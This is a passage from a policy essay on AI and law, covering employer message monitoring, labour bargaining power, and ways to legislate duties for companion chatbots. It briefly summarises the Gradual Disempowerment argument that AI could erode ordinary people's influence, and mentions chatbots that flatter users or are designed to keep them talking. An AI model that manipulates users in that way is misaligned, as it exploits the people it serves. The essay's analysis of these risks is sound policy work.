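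In 2019 the EU required online marketplaces to give sellers at least 15 days' notice of changes to their terms, and reasons for suspending an account. The rule generally doesn't cover companies that sell access to an AI model, because they aren't marketplaces. Legislators could follow this precedent by requiring developers to give similar notice before they retire a model. They could also require developers to share test results with institutions that use the model to judge people.

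Such a rule should not excuse the institution. Keeping employers responsible for the software they buy, as Aloisi and De Stefano propose, also gives them a reason to demand better terms from developers.

### When reading every message costs almost nothing

AI can also change a relationship that the law already covers. For example, it could strengthen employers, as Kim warned. As a rough illustration, suppose a company has 500 staff who each send 40 messages a day, averaging 100 words. Reading all 20,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take about 167 hours, or a day's work for 21 people. A language model could process them for $2, assuming a price of $1 per million words.

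Older monitoring software could search for words such as "union", but staff could avoid them. A language model can look for complaints, friendships and signs that people are planning something together, however they phrase it.

Some older rules take the scale of monitoring into account. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights held that national courts must examine, among other things, how extensive the monitoring was, whether the employer gave notice, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. The case did not involve language models, but software that reads everything would fare badly under that test.

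American employers can generally read messages on their own systems, though federal labour law restricts spying on union activity. A worker has to discover the spying before she can complain about it. The greater harm may come before any complaint, because staff who expect software to read their messages have good reason not to organise by message at all. The EU's Platform Work Directive addresses this by requiring a private channel for couriers, but EU law has no equivalent for warehouse staff.

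### Bargaining power when software can do the work

Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, see technology as a distraction from the real problem of excessive employer power. They blame weak wage growth on the decline of unions, the erosion of the minimum wage and changes in economic policy, and observe that faster productivity growth has not historically come with higher unemployment or inequality. On this view, the best AI policy is to strengthen social insurance, reduce barriers to unions and keep unemployment low.

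Their argument supports regulating the relationship first, and their remedies would help workers however AI develops. But it assumes that policy sets bargaining power and that technology largely doesn't change it. Suppose 100 claims handlers at an insurance company go on strike and all claims stop. If software can later process 70% of the claims, the same strike stops only 30%. The union has the same members and legal rights, but its threat is much weaker.

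Evidence from 2025 was mixed on whether AI was already replacing white-collar workers. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed jobs, while older workers in the same jobs were largely unaffected. Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no effect on earnings or hours in Danish data up to 2024. Both studies predate the most capable models of 2026, so neither is a good guide to the size of the effect now.

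The American pattern would be hard for labour law to address, because companies that need fewer people can hire fewer beginners instead of dismissing staff. Someone who never gets a job has no dismissal to challenge and no works council to represent her. A works council can negotiate over how the company uses software, but it generally cannot make the company hire.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument beyond work, arguing that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. If AI supplies more of what institutions need, ordinary people could lose influence without a sudden takeover. Losses in one area could speed up losses in another, for example if companies with few workers use their profits to lobby for weaker labour laws.

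Pensioners are a counterexample, since they keep strong legal protection without working, largely because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes may also count for less once a government depends less on its citizens' labour and taxes. Nobody can yet test that claim, and the hiring figures don't settle it, but it is still a reason to write collective rights into law while workers have enough leverage to win them.

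### Three ways to add a relationship

Legislators can list the relationships they want to regulate, let officials extend the list, or write a general clause for courts to apply. A general clause might impose a duty of loyalty on any company that invites people's trust and gains control over them.

| Test | Fixed list | List that officials extend | General clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Good if the terms are clear | Good, with notice of changes | Poor until courts have decided several cases |
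| Lobbying | Over each definition and exemption | Over each addition, often with less publicity | Mostly over replacing the clause with detailed rules |
| Overreach | Usually limited to the listed cases | Limited by the criteria officials must apply | Companies may restrict harmless services to be safe |
| Delay | Until legislators act again | Shorter, if officials use the power | Until somebody brings a case and wins |

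**Predictability.** Companion chatbot laws that list banned features can be unclear too. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says New York's new law leaves several banned features broadly worded or undefined. A provider may struggle to tell friendly conversation from prohibited flattery. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Ambrose counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warned of a patchwork that would complicate compliance.

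Officials can make a broad term clearer without new legislation. In August 2026 Colorado's attorney general proposed factors for deciding whether a provider had taken "reasonable measures", including its testing and monitoring. Richards and Hartzog argue that courts also clarify broad terms over time, as they have with negligence. They also think some vagueness is useful, because a company that doesn't know exactly what the law prohibits may be more cautious.

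Detailed definitions give companies something specific to lobby for. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to word state rules so as to exempt some of their main products. General clauses face pressure to become more specific. Britain originally planned a broad duty of care for online platforms, but Fraser and colleagues say it became a set of fairly specific rules that protect companies from liability if they comply. In Australia, companies drafted the code and the regulator approved it, which brings in technical knowledge but could let the companies influence their regulator too much.

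A company that is unsure of its legal duties may withdraw a useful service. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, warns in *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) that vague duties of care or loyalty could make companion chatbots harder to use for minors and perhaps for everyone. Richards and Hartzog's proposed duty, which grows with a company's power over its users, would reduce this risk for small firms.

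Bans need more precision than other duties. A company should know in advance which products it may not sell, whereas some uncertainty over how carefully it must test a lawful product is more reasonable. Oxford University Press suggests that this is why the EU AI Act uses an open-ended test of unequal power when the European Commission considers new high-risk uses, but not in the Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people.

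Legislation can come too late to prevent harm. State legislators regulated companion chatbots quickly, but only after deaths had drawn attention to them. Congress has been slower. The House passed a package of children's online safety bills in June 2026, and a Senate committee then advanced competing proposals, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The power to amend a list doesn't guarantee speed either, since the Commission has never used its power to add a high-risk use.

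Courts can be even slower. Around 2019, about five years after Balkin's proposal, LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* noted that no court had recognised an information fiduciary under the common law. But a general clause already in force can cover a new relationship before legislators write rules for it. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their existing consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults.

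The best design would combine the three. A statute could impose a general duty on companies that invite and control people's trust, list relationships where the duty is presumed to apply, and let officials extend that list. Companion apps would be on it from the start, and their providers could try to show that a particular product creates no dependence. An unforeseen product would still fall under the general duty. Specific bans would remain in a fixed list.

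*Reforming the EU's GDPR and AI Act* (Czarnocki, 2025) proposes making loyalty central to data protection law and repealing the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. That would reduce paperwork, but a duty of loyalty to the people whose data a company processes would do little to protect a hospital attacked by a stranger using the company's model.

A general duty also needs someone who can enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, individuals can sue under California's 2025 law, but only the attorney general can enforce New York's. If the woman going through a divorce lived in New York, she would have to persuade the attorney general to take up her case, and she would first have to know that the chatbot's design, not her own loneliness, had kept her talking.
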